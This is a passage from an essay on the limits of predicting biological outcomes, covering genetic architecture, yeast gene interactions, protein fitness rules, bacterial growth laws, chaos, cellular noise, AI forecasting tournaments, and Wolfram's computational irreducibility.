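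If the omnigenic model is right, there is some hope of finding mediators, because the peripheral genes act through the core ones. But nobody has yet replaced the 12,111 height variants with a short list of core-gene activities. To do so, researchers would probably have to measure those activities in the growing bones of a great many children.

In *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits*, Simons, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) found that 95 traits had very similar patterns of variant frequencies and effects once they allowed for two numbers per trait. One is roughly how many places in the genome can affect the trait, and the other is how much each place contributes. These numbers help forecast how many variants the next large study will find, but they don't help predict an individual child's height.

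A trait with many causes is not necessarily hard to control. *Challenges in understanding common disease*, a sceptical response to the omnigenic paper, gives statins as an example. A great many genetic variants affect people's blood fats, yet statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease by blocking a single enzyme. The variants explain why blood fats differ between people, but a drug can act on something that is nearly the same in everyone.

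### Removing genes two and three at a time

Height studies are poor at detecting interactions between genetic variants because particular combinations are rare. In yeast, researchers can make the combinations themselves. They measure how fast each single mutant grows relative to normal yeast, then multiply the two rates to predict the double mutant's growth. If one mutation reduces growth to 80% of normal and another to 90%, the double mutant should grow at 72% without an interaction. Slower growth, such as 50%, means the two genes have a negative interaction, and faster growth means they have a positive one.

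*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo, VanderSluis et al., 2016) describes about 23 million yeast double mutants, covering most of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. It reports about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, but the average gene interacted with only about 3% of the genes tested.

The interactions also had a good deal of structure. When two essential genes coded for parts of the same protein complex, they interacted negatively in 63% of cases, about 15 times the usual rate. Genes with similar interaction partners tended to do related jobs. One essential gene of unknown function had partners much like those of genes that trim and finish RNA messages, and laboratory tests confirmed that it does the same work. A good reasoner could learn a lot from this map, but producing it required making 23 million mutants.

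Combinations of three genes are a bigger problem than pairs. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, tested 195,666 triple mutants and found 3,196 that grew worse than expected from the single and double mutants. These interactions were usually weaker than those between pairs, and about two-thirds strengthened an interaction already visible in a pair. But yeast has about 36 billion possible triples, and Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that the full network of three-way interactions is about 100 times as large as the network of pairs. Testing every triple would take more than 180,000 studies the size of theirs.

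Some of these interactions depend on the formula used to calculate them. Suppose that each of three mutations alone reduces growth to 80%, and that each pair reduces it to 50%. The formula that Kuzmin and colleagues used predicts 17.6% for the triple mutant, because it subtracts the shortfalls of the pairs. A formula based on ratios predicts 24.4%. If the triple mutant grows at 20%, the interaction is positive by the first formula and negative by the second. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) argue for ratios in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*. When they re-analysed 7,957 three-way interactions from two yeast studies, 12% changed sign. They also found nearly 500 negative interactions that the original analysis had not reported, so the complexity remains even with the ratio formula.

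Larger interactions exist. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, traced an unusual colony shape in yeast to five places in the genome. Deleting the relevant gene at any one of the five abolished the shape. *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* cites reports of interactions among seven genes and among more than twenty. A trait that requires all five genes is still much easier to discover than parity, because yeast that lack any one of them never have the shape, so each gene correlates with the shape on its own.

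### Changes within one protein

Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences. If every amino acid's effect depended on all the others, nobody could predict what a new sequence would do without making it. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) tested for this dependence in 20 published datasets. The experimenters had varied 3 to 16 positions in a protein, made most of the possible combinations, and measured a property such as how tightly the protein bound its target.

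Park and colleagues calculated each amino acid's average effect over all the sequences that contained it, which is Fisher's method applied to a protein. These effects alone explained a median of 91% of the variance in sequences not used for fitting. Adding interactions between pairs raised the median to 96%, and the lowest for any dataset was 92%. At most 2% of the sequences in any dataset departed strongly from the predictions.

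Two choices made the proteins look this simple. First, Park and colleagues allowed for the limits of the measurements by passing the sum of the effects through an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling. If a protein's binding is already too weak to detect, a harmful mutation appears to do nothing, and that can look like an interaction. Without the curve, the median for single effects was 59%. Second, they averaged over all sequences. When they instead measured every mutation's effect against one natural protein, the median accuracy for sequences with more mutations fell below 20%. Earlier reports of widespread complex interactions may have come partly from using a single reference protein.

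In every dataset but one, between 6 and 44 effects were enough to explain 90% of the variance. Identifying those few effects could still take a lot of data. A random sample had to include a median of 5% of all possible sequences, and 25% in the worst case. For one antibody, ten effects were enough, but it took about 16,000 of the 65,536 variants to identify them, because 99.9% of the variants showed no measurable binding. For another antibody with the same number of possible variants, a sample of 99 variants was enough.

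These results may not hold for larger changes. Most of each protein stayed the same, which presumably preserved its folded shape, and Park and colleagues expect more complicated rules where a change in one part of a protein alters how another part behaves. Work on protein stability has reached similar conclusions. In *One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025), the biologist Albert Escobedo compares proteins to Lego rather than Jenga, because changes that threaten the whole structure are rare and predictable. His team built a model from one protein in the SH3 family and compared it with 51,159 natural relatives. But AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals Simplified Rules for Predicting Protein Behavior* (2024) notes that a related study did not capture interactions among three or more mutations, and that drug developers would still have to test its predictions experimentally.

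### Growth laws in bacteria

The bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, but a few numbers describe how fast it grows. Scott, Gunderson and colleagues (2010), in *Interdependence of Cell Growth and Gene Expression*, grew it on foods of different quality and measured the ratio of RNA to protein, *r*. This ratio indicates how much of the cell consists of ribosomes, the machines that make protein. On better food the growth rate, *λ*, was higher, and *r* rose with it in a straight line:

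*r* = *r*₀ + *λ*/*κₜ*.

Here *r*₀ is a constant and *κₜ* reflects how fast the ribosomes work. The researchers then kept the food the same and slowed the ribosomes with an antibiotic. The cells made more ribosomes and grew more slowly, along a second line:

*r* = *r*ₘₐₓ − *λ*/*κₙ*,

where *r*ₘₐₓ is another constant and *κₙ* reflects the quality of the food. Both equations have to hold at once, so

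*λ* = (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀) × *κₜκₙ* / (*κₜ* + *κₙ*).

The explanation is that a cell's total protein is limited, so the more of it goes to ribosomes, the less is left for the enzymes that process food. This led to a prediction about a different kind of experiment, in which researchers force the cell to make a useless protein. Growth should fall in a straight line as that protein's share of the total rises, reaching half the normal rate at 24% and zero at about 48%. The measurements followed the predicted line, and the theory had no remaining constants to adjust.

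Biologists found these laws by measurement rather than deriving them from the 4,000 genes. Researchers in Copenhagen noticed in 1958 that a bacterium's composition depends mainly on its growth rate, whatever food produces that rate, and the later equations came from further measurements. The laws don't give *κₙ* for an unfamiliar food, but growing the cells on it once is enough to measure it. The laws apply to steady growth and don't predict how long a cell will take to adjust when its food changes.

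### Four proteins in a fly embryo

About three hours after a fly lays an egg, the cells along the embryo's length are already taking on different roles. Signals left by the mother at the two ends control four gap genes, whose proteins vary in amount from head to tail. The gap genes in turn control the pair-rule genes, which switch on in stripes that foreshadow the segments of the body. (A famous earlier theory of the stripes turned out to be wrong.)

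Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Decoding of Cellular Identities in a Genetic Network*, asked how precisely the four gap proteins specify a cell's position. They measured all four together in normal embryos and recorded the average amounts at each position, along with how much these varied from one embryo to the next. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a cell with protein levels *g* is at position *x*:

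*P*(*x* | *g*) ∝ *P*(*g* | *x*) × *P*(*x*).

The amount of one protein leaves a cell's position ambiguous, because the same amount occurs in several places. The amounts of all four proteins together locate a cell to within about 1% of the embryo's length, roughly the width of one cell.

The more demanding test used mutant embryos that lacked one or more of the mother's signals. These embryos have abnormal amounts of the gap proteins, and their stripes are shifted or missing. The researchers applied the formula from normal embryos unchanged, predicting a stripe wherever a mutant's cells had the protein levels that normally go with it. The predictions agreed well with the observed stripes. This is good evidence that the gap proteins are mediators, since changing the mother's signals affected the stripes as the four protein levels implied. But the researchers knew which four proteins to measure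 only because geneticists had spent decades studying mutant flies.

### Which questions have compressed

Biologists have found short descriptions of steady bacterial growth, position in the fly embryo, and modest changes to a protein that keeps its shape. They have not found one that predicts a person's height from DNA, although adding up the effects of individual genetic variants gives a partial prediction. They also cannot predict in general which sets of three or more genes a yeast cell can lose and still survive.

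One plausible reason for the difference is that some processes in an organism pass through a bottleneck. The stripe genes respond to a handful of proteins, so measuring those proteins gives most of the information that affects the stripes. Everything a growing bacterium makes draws on the same limited supply of protein. No such bottleneck is known between a person's DNA and adult height, which thousands of genes influence over nearly two decades.

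The number of variables needed also depends on when one measures. A doctor can usually predict an older child's adult height better from the child's current height and an X-ray of bone maturity than from the child's whole genome. Those two measurements already reflect much of the effect of the child's genes and diet. However, they come too late for a prediction at birth, and they do not show which genes were responsible.

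Cancer has features of both kinds. The chain from RAS to ERK is a bottleneck, which is why blocking one protein in it can shrink a melanoma. But a tumour often has several large genetic changes, and a drug adds another disturbance. In this it resembles a yeast triple mutant more than a person who is slightly taller than average. Adding up effects estimated across many patients may well miss the combination of changes that makes one patient's tumour resistant.

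## Chaos and random variation

Someone who knew every variable that affects a tumour, and exactly how they combine, could still fail to predict what it will do, because no instrument can measure those variables exactly. A small measurement error usually causes only a small error in the forecast. In a chaotic system, though, the error grows exponentially, and the forecast soon becomes useless however intelligent the forecaster is.

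### The prediction horizon

Suppose that a measurement of a system's starting state is off by *δ*₀ and that errors grow at a steady rate *λ*. After a time *t*, the forecast is off by *δ*₀e^(*λt*). If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecast is good until

*T* = ln(Δ / *δ*₀) / *λ*.

This horizon applies to a reasoner who makes no mistakes. The predictions of a worse one will fail sooner. Thinking harder cannot extend the horizon, because *λ* depends on the system and *δ*₀ on the instruments. Better instruments can, but each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only 2.3/*λ*.

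AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculates how far ahead a simplified game of pinball can be predicted. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the others. A small error in the ball's path changes where it hits the curved edge of a disk, and so the angle at which it leaves. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least twice the distance between disks divided by their radius, or 2 × 5/2 = 5. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it.

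| Error at the start | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement makes about four more bounces predictable. AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the limit on precision because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. A pinball is so heavy that this principle alone would allow a far smaller error, although the jiggling of atoms in the disks would probably interfere first. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because measuring the ball ten million times more precisely than the width of an atom would add only about ten bounces.

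### What the horizon rules out

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform humans at nearly everything. It may be unable to do much better than humans at a task that is too easy, like tic-tac-toe, or too hard for anyone, like predicting a long run of pinball bounces. Chess lies in between, and computers have become far better at it than people. The paper's main natural example is the weather. It says that after about ten days, detailed simulations predict the weather less accurately than the historical averages for the place.

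Much about a chaotic system can remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is easy to estimate. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

Good pinball players deal with chaos mostly by avoiding it. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, where its path is predictable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. He argued that someone with a trustworthy and very capable adviser would ask it for plans rather than predictions of unpredictable things, and it would choose plans that didn't depend on such predictions. A surgeon who removes an entire tumour, for example, doesn't need to know which of its cells would have become resistant to a drug.

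Another commenter argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push has large effects later. This is true for someone who can keep measuring the system and pushing it. A player who could locate the pinball to within 0.1 millimetres and correct its path after every bounce could keep the error to about half a millimetre indefinitely, even though she could predict only three bounces ahead. If she could no longer measure or correct its path, she would lose control within a few bounces. Steering a chaotic system therefore requires instruments as well as intelligence.

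A more general objection is that the argument from chaos would also make human planning hopeless, yet people already plan successfully in a world full of chaotic systems. To show that a better reasoner would gain little, one would have to show that humans have already found most of the regularities there are to find. Chaos theory doesn't establish that, and AI Impacts itself says in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that humans are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

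### Chance in cells, worms and tumours

Even a perfect measurement of a cell would soon go out of date, because random events keep changing the cell. Molecules react when they happen to collide, and many kinds are present in small numbers. If a cell makes and destroys a protein at random and has *N* copies on average, the number typically varies by about √*N*. That is 1% of the average for a protein with 10,000 copies, but 32% for one with ten. Tracking every molecule would not help for long, because small errors in the tracking grow with each collision, and molecules in water collide more than a trillion times a second.

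Michael Elowitz and colleagues measured this randomness in *E. coli* in 2002. They gave each bacterium two genes for fluorescent proteins, one cyan and one yellow, with identical control sequences. Anything that affected the whole cell, such as its supply of ribosomes, should have made both colours brighter or both dimmer. But in some cells one colour was bright and the other dim, so part of the variation came from chance events at the individual genes. This chance variation was larger when the genes were less active.

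Whole animals differ by chance too. The worm *C. elegans* usually fertilises itself, so the worms in a laboratory population are nearly identical genetically. On the same food at the same temperature, some die after about ten days and others live for thirty. Someone who knew only their genes and living conditions could not tell which worms would die early.

In 2005, researchers at the University of Colorado attached a fluorescent marker to a gene that responds to heat in worms, warmed the worms briefly as young adults and sorted them by brightness. Brightness predicted as much as a fourfold difference in remaining lifespan. The differences in brightness weren't inherited, and the researchers thought they probably reflected a hidden difference in the worms' condition. So some of the variation in lifespan that looked like pure chance could be predicted early in adulthood.

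Nobody can predict which cell in a tumour will acquire a particular resistance mutation, but after enough cell divisions a doctor can be almost certain that some cell has. Suppose that the mutation arises on average once in a billion divisions, a plausible rate for a change to one letter of DNA. A tumour that has gone through a billion divisions has a 63% chance of having produced it at least once, and one that has gone through ten billion has a 99.995% chance.

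The number of resistant cells is much harder to forecast, because it depends on when the mutation happened. If the tumour had a thousand cells at the time, roughly one cell in a thousand will carry the mutation, and if it had a million, roughly one in a million will. No reasoner can know the number before the mutation happens, though a sensitive enough assay can measure it afterwards.

Byrnes's reply works fairly well here. If resistance to each of two drugs needs a different mutation, each with a rate of one in a billion, the chance that any cell in the larger tumour has both is below one in a million. A doctor who gives the drugs together doesn't need to predict either mutation. The difficulty is finding two drugs for which no single mutation causes resistance to both. In colorectal cancer, for instance, one RAS mutation can cause resistance to drugs against BRAF and EGFR at once.

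### Whether the body amplifies differences or damps them

Randomness in a cell matters little if the rest of the organism corrects it. In the horizon formula, such correction corresponds to a negative *λ*, which means that small differences die away instead of growing as they do when *λ* is positive.

The arithmetic is much the same for a resistant cell multiplying in a treated tumour, although this isn't strictly chaos. The factor is two per cell division instead of five per bounce. One cell needs 30 doublings to become a billion, and an assay a thousand times as sensitive would detect its descendants ten doublings earlier. If the population doubles every month, the patient gets ten months' extra warning, which could be very valuable. Logarithmic returns are therefore discouraging only when differences grow quickly compared with the time one wants to look ahead.

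The best evidence for true chaos in living things comes from nerve cells. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers showed flashing light to retinas from salamanders and people. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9, the response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, the response was chaotic. So the same tissue can be predictable or chaotic depending on the conditions. Researchers still disagree about whether recordings of normal activity across the whole brain show chaos or just noise.

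In recordings of epileptic seizures, which are clearer, uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. AI Impacts concludes that even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least where the brain is chaotic. But AI Impacts is confusing the time an error takes to double with the time the forecast lasts. At the rate seen in seizures, someone who knew the starting state to one part in a million could forecast for 20 doublings, or 6 to 10 seconds. That is still too short to help much in predicting what a person will do tomorrow.

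Elsewhere in the body, feedback usually damps disturbances. After a meal, a healthy person's blood sugar rises and then returns to about its earlier level within a few hours, because the rise triggers the release of insulin. If feedback removes half of a disturbance every hour, only about a thousandth is left after ten hours. Predicting tomorrow morning's blood sugar therefore requires little knowledge of tonight's dinner.

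Development is also very reliable. The worms whose lifespans differ threefold nearly all reach adulthood with the same 959 body cells, produced by almost the same sequence of divisions. In the 1890s, the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. Identical twins usually grow to within a few centimetres of each other's height, despite nearly two decades of different meals, illnesses and random events in their cells.

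Averaging also protects many outcomes. If the amount of a protein varies by 30% from cell to cell, and the cells vary independently, the average over a million cells varies by only 0.03%. A tissue that depends on the combined output of its cells can therefore be very steady even though each cell is erratic. AI Impacts similarly argues that if some level of the brain between molecules and behaviour isn't chaotic, averaging at that level would shield behaviour from the noise below. Averaging doesn't protect against the rare resistant cell, which makes cancer a harder case than most of physiology.

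### Irreducible error

The error in a prediction has one part that better reasoning can remove and another that it can't. Suppose that a forecaster has information *X* and uses it to make a prediction *f* of an outcome *Y*. Her average squared error is

E[(*Y* − *f*)²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(E[*Y* | *X*] − *f*)²].

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the variation that remains among cases that look identical to her. The second measures how far her prediction falls short of the best one possible from the same information. Intelligence alone can reduce only the second term, though new measurements can reduce the first.

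The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts for yes-or-no outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If 60% of patients respond to a drug and nothing in their records distinguishes those who do, the best possible forecast is 60% for everybody, which scores 0.24. If a new test then splits the patients into two equal groups with response rates of 90% and 30%, the best possible score falls to 0.15, which no analysis of the old records could have achieved.

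Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are often close to this limit comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, their Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing against expecting sudden, radical change from AI. They made two concrete predictions, neither about biology: AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

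### How AI forecasting stands in 2026

AI has quickly caught up with professional forecasters. In tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI systems competes with ten professionals. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and negative scores mean the humans were more accurate. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026, according to Metaculus, it had reached −1.25 on 99 questions, with a margin of error that included zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system in spring, but only four did in summer.

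Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this and adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer.)

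It also suggests that some AI systems largely copy prediction-market prices, since one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants, human or AI, had reliably beaten those prices. That could mean the market is close to the best possible forecast, or only that nobody has yet found a way to improve on it.

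*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. That looks premature given the tournament results. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not beat them by much. Parity doesn't confirm their prediction either, because an AI that will later surpass humans would also match them for a while. Several more years without a clear AI lead would be better evidence of a limit.

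Football gives some idea of what a limit on prediction might look like. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast 104 matches and had similar scores. The best, a version of Google's Gemini, had a Brier score of 0.497 in forecasts made two hours before each match, compared with 0.498 for the bookmakers. Assigning equal chances to a win, a draw and a loss would score 0.667. But the models and the bookmakers had much of the same information, so they might also fail to account for the same factors.

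Football may be a poor guide to other subjects because leagues match teams evenly to keep results uncertain, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* The post discusses a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film revenues. In the study's sports data, the markets improved on a coin toss by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus professionals improve on it by about 0.13, mostly on geopolitics. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast much better than the best humans, but his rough estimates of the gain are modest. If today's markets gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI would have given it 54 to 62%.

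### From elections to cells

Extending Narayanan and Kapoor's claim to biology assumes that people already predict nearly as well as their data allow, but they are still far from that limit when predicting height from DNA. Height is about 80% heritable, so roughly 20% of its variance can't be predicted from DNA alone. The score from common variants leaves about 60% unexplained, even with computers and data on millions of people.

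It also assumes that the limit will stay roughly where it is. A political forecaster can read more news but can't scan every voter's brain, whereas biologists regularly invent ways to measure what they previously had to treat as chance, as the Colorado group did with its worms. These gains come from measurement, though a good reasoner might think of a new assay sooner.

Biologists can also estimate the limit directly. They can grow a thousand genetically identical worms under the same conditions and record how much their lifespans vary. That spread is the irreducible error in predicting lifespan for anyone who knows only the genes and the conditions. Election forecasters cannot make the same measurement, because each election happens once and nobody can observe how often it would have gone the other way.

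Most questions in medicine are conditional. A doctor wants to know whether a tumour will shrink if the patient takes a drug, and whether it would have shrunk without it. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought them weaker than top superforecasters. Their parity with humans on elections and company results is therefore weak evidence of how well they would choose a treatment. Conditional answers are hard to score in politics because only one of the two possibilities ever happens, but a laboratory can test both by treating one dish of tumour cells and leaving an identical dish alone.

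## Claims that there is no shortcut, or no model at all

Chaos limits forecasters who cannot measure a system's starting state exactly. Some systems may be hard to predict even when the forecaster knows the starting state perfectly, because she would have to work through every step of the process to learn how it ends. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility and thinks it is common in living things. A few theorists go further and argue that no model could predict an organism, however much work went into it.

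### Running every step

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of squares, called cells, each black or white. All the cells change at once, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255.

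Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other cell stays as it is. The table shows what happens to a single black cell.

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | □□□□□□□■ |
| 1 | □□□□□□■■ |
| 2 | □□□□□■■■ |
| 3 | □□□□■■□■ |
| 4 | □□□■■■■■ |
| 5 | □□■■□□□■ |
| 6 | □■■■□□■■ |
| 7 | ■■□■□■■■ |

The left edge of the pattern that rule 110 produces is easy to predict, because it moves out by one cell at every step. The cells behind it follow no obvious pattern. Wolfram had to run the rule to find out that they settle into a repeating form after 2,780 steps. With a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can.

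In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram contrasts irreducibility with chaos. A forecaster who runs rule 110 has all the information there is, but is limited by the amount of computation required.

A chaotic process can still have a shortcut. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping anything before the decimal point each time. A small error doubles at every step, so a starting number that is off by one part in a billion gives useless predictions after about 30 steps. But anyone who knew the starting number exactly could jump to step *t* by multiplying it by 2^*t* and dropping anything before the decimal point.

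Irreducibility limits how many steps a forecaster can skip, but not how fast she can compute them. Running rule 110 for a million steps from one black cell means updating about 500 billion cells, which a laptop can do in minutes. Simulating a living cell takes far more computation. A bacterium contains roughly 20 billion water molecules, and a computer that performed 10^18 operations a second would need hours to simulate one second of their collisions, even if each collision took only one operation. Anyone who wants to predict how a tumour will behave will therefore have to leave out most of the molecular detail.

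### Shortcuts at a larger scale

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how much one can leave out. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for ways to coarse-grain Wolfram's 256 rules, which means replacing the detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some large-scale features. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and replaced each block with a single cell, using a recipe *P*. Then they looked for a new rule *B* that satisfied

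*P*(*A* run for *N* × *t* steps) = *B* run for *t* steps from *P*(start),

where *A* is the original rule. Blurring the final picture, in other words, has to give the same result as blurring the starting row and running the simpler rule from there. They required this to hold exactly, for every possible starting row.

Rule 146 is an example. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it is white. From most starting rows this produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three cells were. The groups then follow rule 128, under which the only change is that solid black regions shrink steadily from both ends.

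Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier. A run of 1,001 black cells will therefore shrink to three after 499 steps, whatever the colours of the cells around it. This makes it possible to calculate at once how long the run will last, but it doesn't help predict the colour of a particular cell in the messy region nearby.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, and they don't know whether the other 16 are impossible to coarse-grain or just need a bigger search. But a coarse-grained rule may be as hard to predict as the original. One of their versions of rule 110 only cuts the number of possible six-cell blocks from 64 to 63. The only predictable version they found carries almost no information. It can be used to predict that the pattern white-black-white-black-white won't appear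 after the start, because rule 110 can never produce it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld later gave a better example in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). It uses an automaton with 14 colours that can carry out any computation. Grouping its cells in pairs produces a four-colour version in which nothing ever changes. This version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything that happens between them. The automaton's inventors had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their colour, which presumably helped. They also argue that almost every automaton becomes simpler at a large enough scale, but this rests on numerical experiments, many of which tested only for patterns that never appear.

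A process can be irreducible in detail and still have features that anyone can predict with little computation. These may or may not be the features people care about. In rule 184, a toy model of traffic, black cells are cars that move right whenever the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs leaves three states, which correspond to empty road, moving traffic and traffic jams, and that is most of what a driver wants to know. Nobody has shown whether tumours have an equally convenient description.

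### Wolfram's artificial organisms

Wolfram accepts that every irreducible process contains what he calls pockets of reducibility, but he doubts that medicine's questions reliably fall inside them. To explore this in *Towards a Computational Formalization for Foundations of Medicine* (2025), he built a four-colour automaton to serve as an artificial organism. It grows from one cell and dies after 101 steps. A "disease" is a change to one cell's colour, and a "treatment" is another such change later.

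Of the 4,383 possible diseases, 380 healed without treatment. Many others shortened the organism's life, and a few caused unlimited growth, like a tumour. Wolfram tried all 1,554 possible treatments for one disease that shortened life. A few restored the normal lifespan exactly, but nearly always left lasting changes elsewhere in the pattern. Treatments applied at neighbouring points often had very different results.

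A diseased organism's width was also a poor predictor of how long it would live, and machine learning on the whole history of widths did hardly better. As a group, the roughly 5% of diseased organisms that were narrower than normal at step 25 lived for a median of only 57 steps, compared with 106 for diseased organisms in general.

This shows that an obvious measurement can fail, which doctors already know, but a better one may still exist. Wolfram himself says that serious machine learning would need many more examples. His organism also has no particular connection to any real one.

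His later work points somewhat the other way. The Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?* (2025) describes automata that he evolved by random mutation to meet simple goals, such as producing four colours in equal numbers. In most of the successful ones, changing a single cell ruined the result. When he also selected for automata that withstood such changes, those that met the goal exactly had simple patterns with a visible mechanism. Complicated behaviour returned when he accepted approximate success.

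If real evolution works like this, we should expect shortcuts wherever an organism has to do something reliably, as when nearly every worm of one species grows the same 959 cells. A shortcut is less likely for predicting a tumour's response to a new drug. Evolution has had plenty of time to make development dependable, but there has been no selection for cells that respond simply to a molecule chemists invented last year.

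In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram tested whether AI could find shortcuts by training a neural network on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour. It predicted the simple parts well but got the complicated parts only roughly right. The network was small, with about 800,000 parameters, and one network's failure can't establish that no shortcut exists. Wolfram answers his title's question with a firm "no", but he is talking about solving all of science. He concedes that people might restrict themselves to questions that have shortcuts, but replies that nature often determines which questions we have to answer. Cancer is a fair example of a question we didn't choose.

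### Hard problems and particular cases

Since rule 110 can carry out any computation, some questions about it are undecidable, such as whether a given pattern will ever die out. No program can answer such a question correctly for every starting row. Wolfram expects undecidability to be widespread in nature. But undecidability here concerns infinitely many starting rows and unlimited time, while a patient is asking about one tumour over the next two months. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Undecidability has no bearing on the difficulty of knowing which one to believe.

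Results about hardness seem more relevant, because they concern problems that a computer could solve given enough time. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam uses chemistry to argue that intelligence runs into steeply rising demands for computation. Even the fastest and least accurate methods for simulating molecules take four times as long when the molecule is twice as big, and the time for exact methods grows much faster. With a trillion times more computing power, a chemist could handle a problem a million times larger if the time grows with the square of the size, but she could add only 40 parts if each added part doubles the time.

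In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies to Naam and others who reason this way. Hardness theorems usually describe the worst case for methods that must always find the exact best answer. The textbook example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. It is intractable in the worst case, but programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million places that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

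Medicine seldom needs the best possible answer either. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five drugs from a list of a thousand, and finding the best could mean checking them all. But if one combination in a thousand is good enough, 5,000 random picks have a 99% chance of including at least one, though a doctor would still need some way to recognise it.

Gwern adds that the theorems describe how the required computation grows, but not how fast anyone can do it. Two reasoners can face the same exponential growth even if one is a thousand times faster or has a thousand times as many computers. Small advantages can also accumulate. If a drug project requires ten correct decisions, someone who gets each one right 80% of the time will succeed in 11% of projects, and someone who does so 90% of the time will succeed in 35%.

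I find this convincing as a reply to Naam, but it doesn't show that any particular problem in biology is easy. Approximation works for the traveling salesman problem because a slightly worse route is still a good route. Under the parity rule, knowing 19 of the 20 switches doesn't help predict the result. Protein folding, which Naam also mentions, is hard in the worst case, yet most proteins in cells fold within seconds or minutes. One has to study a particular problem to know whether an approximate answer is useful and whether typical cases are easier than the worst case.

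### A brain in fifty million bytes

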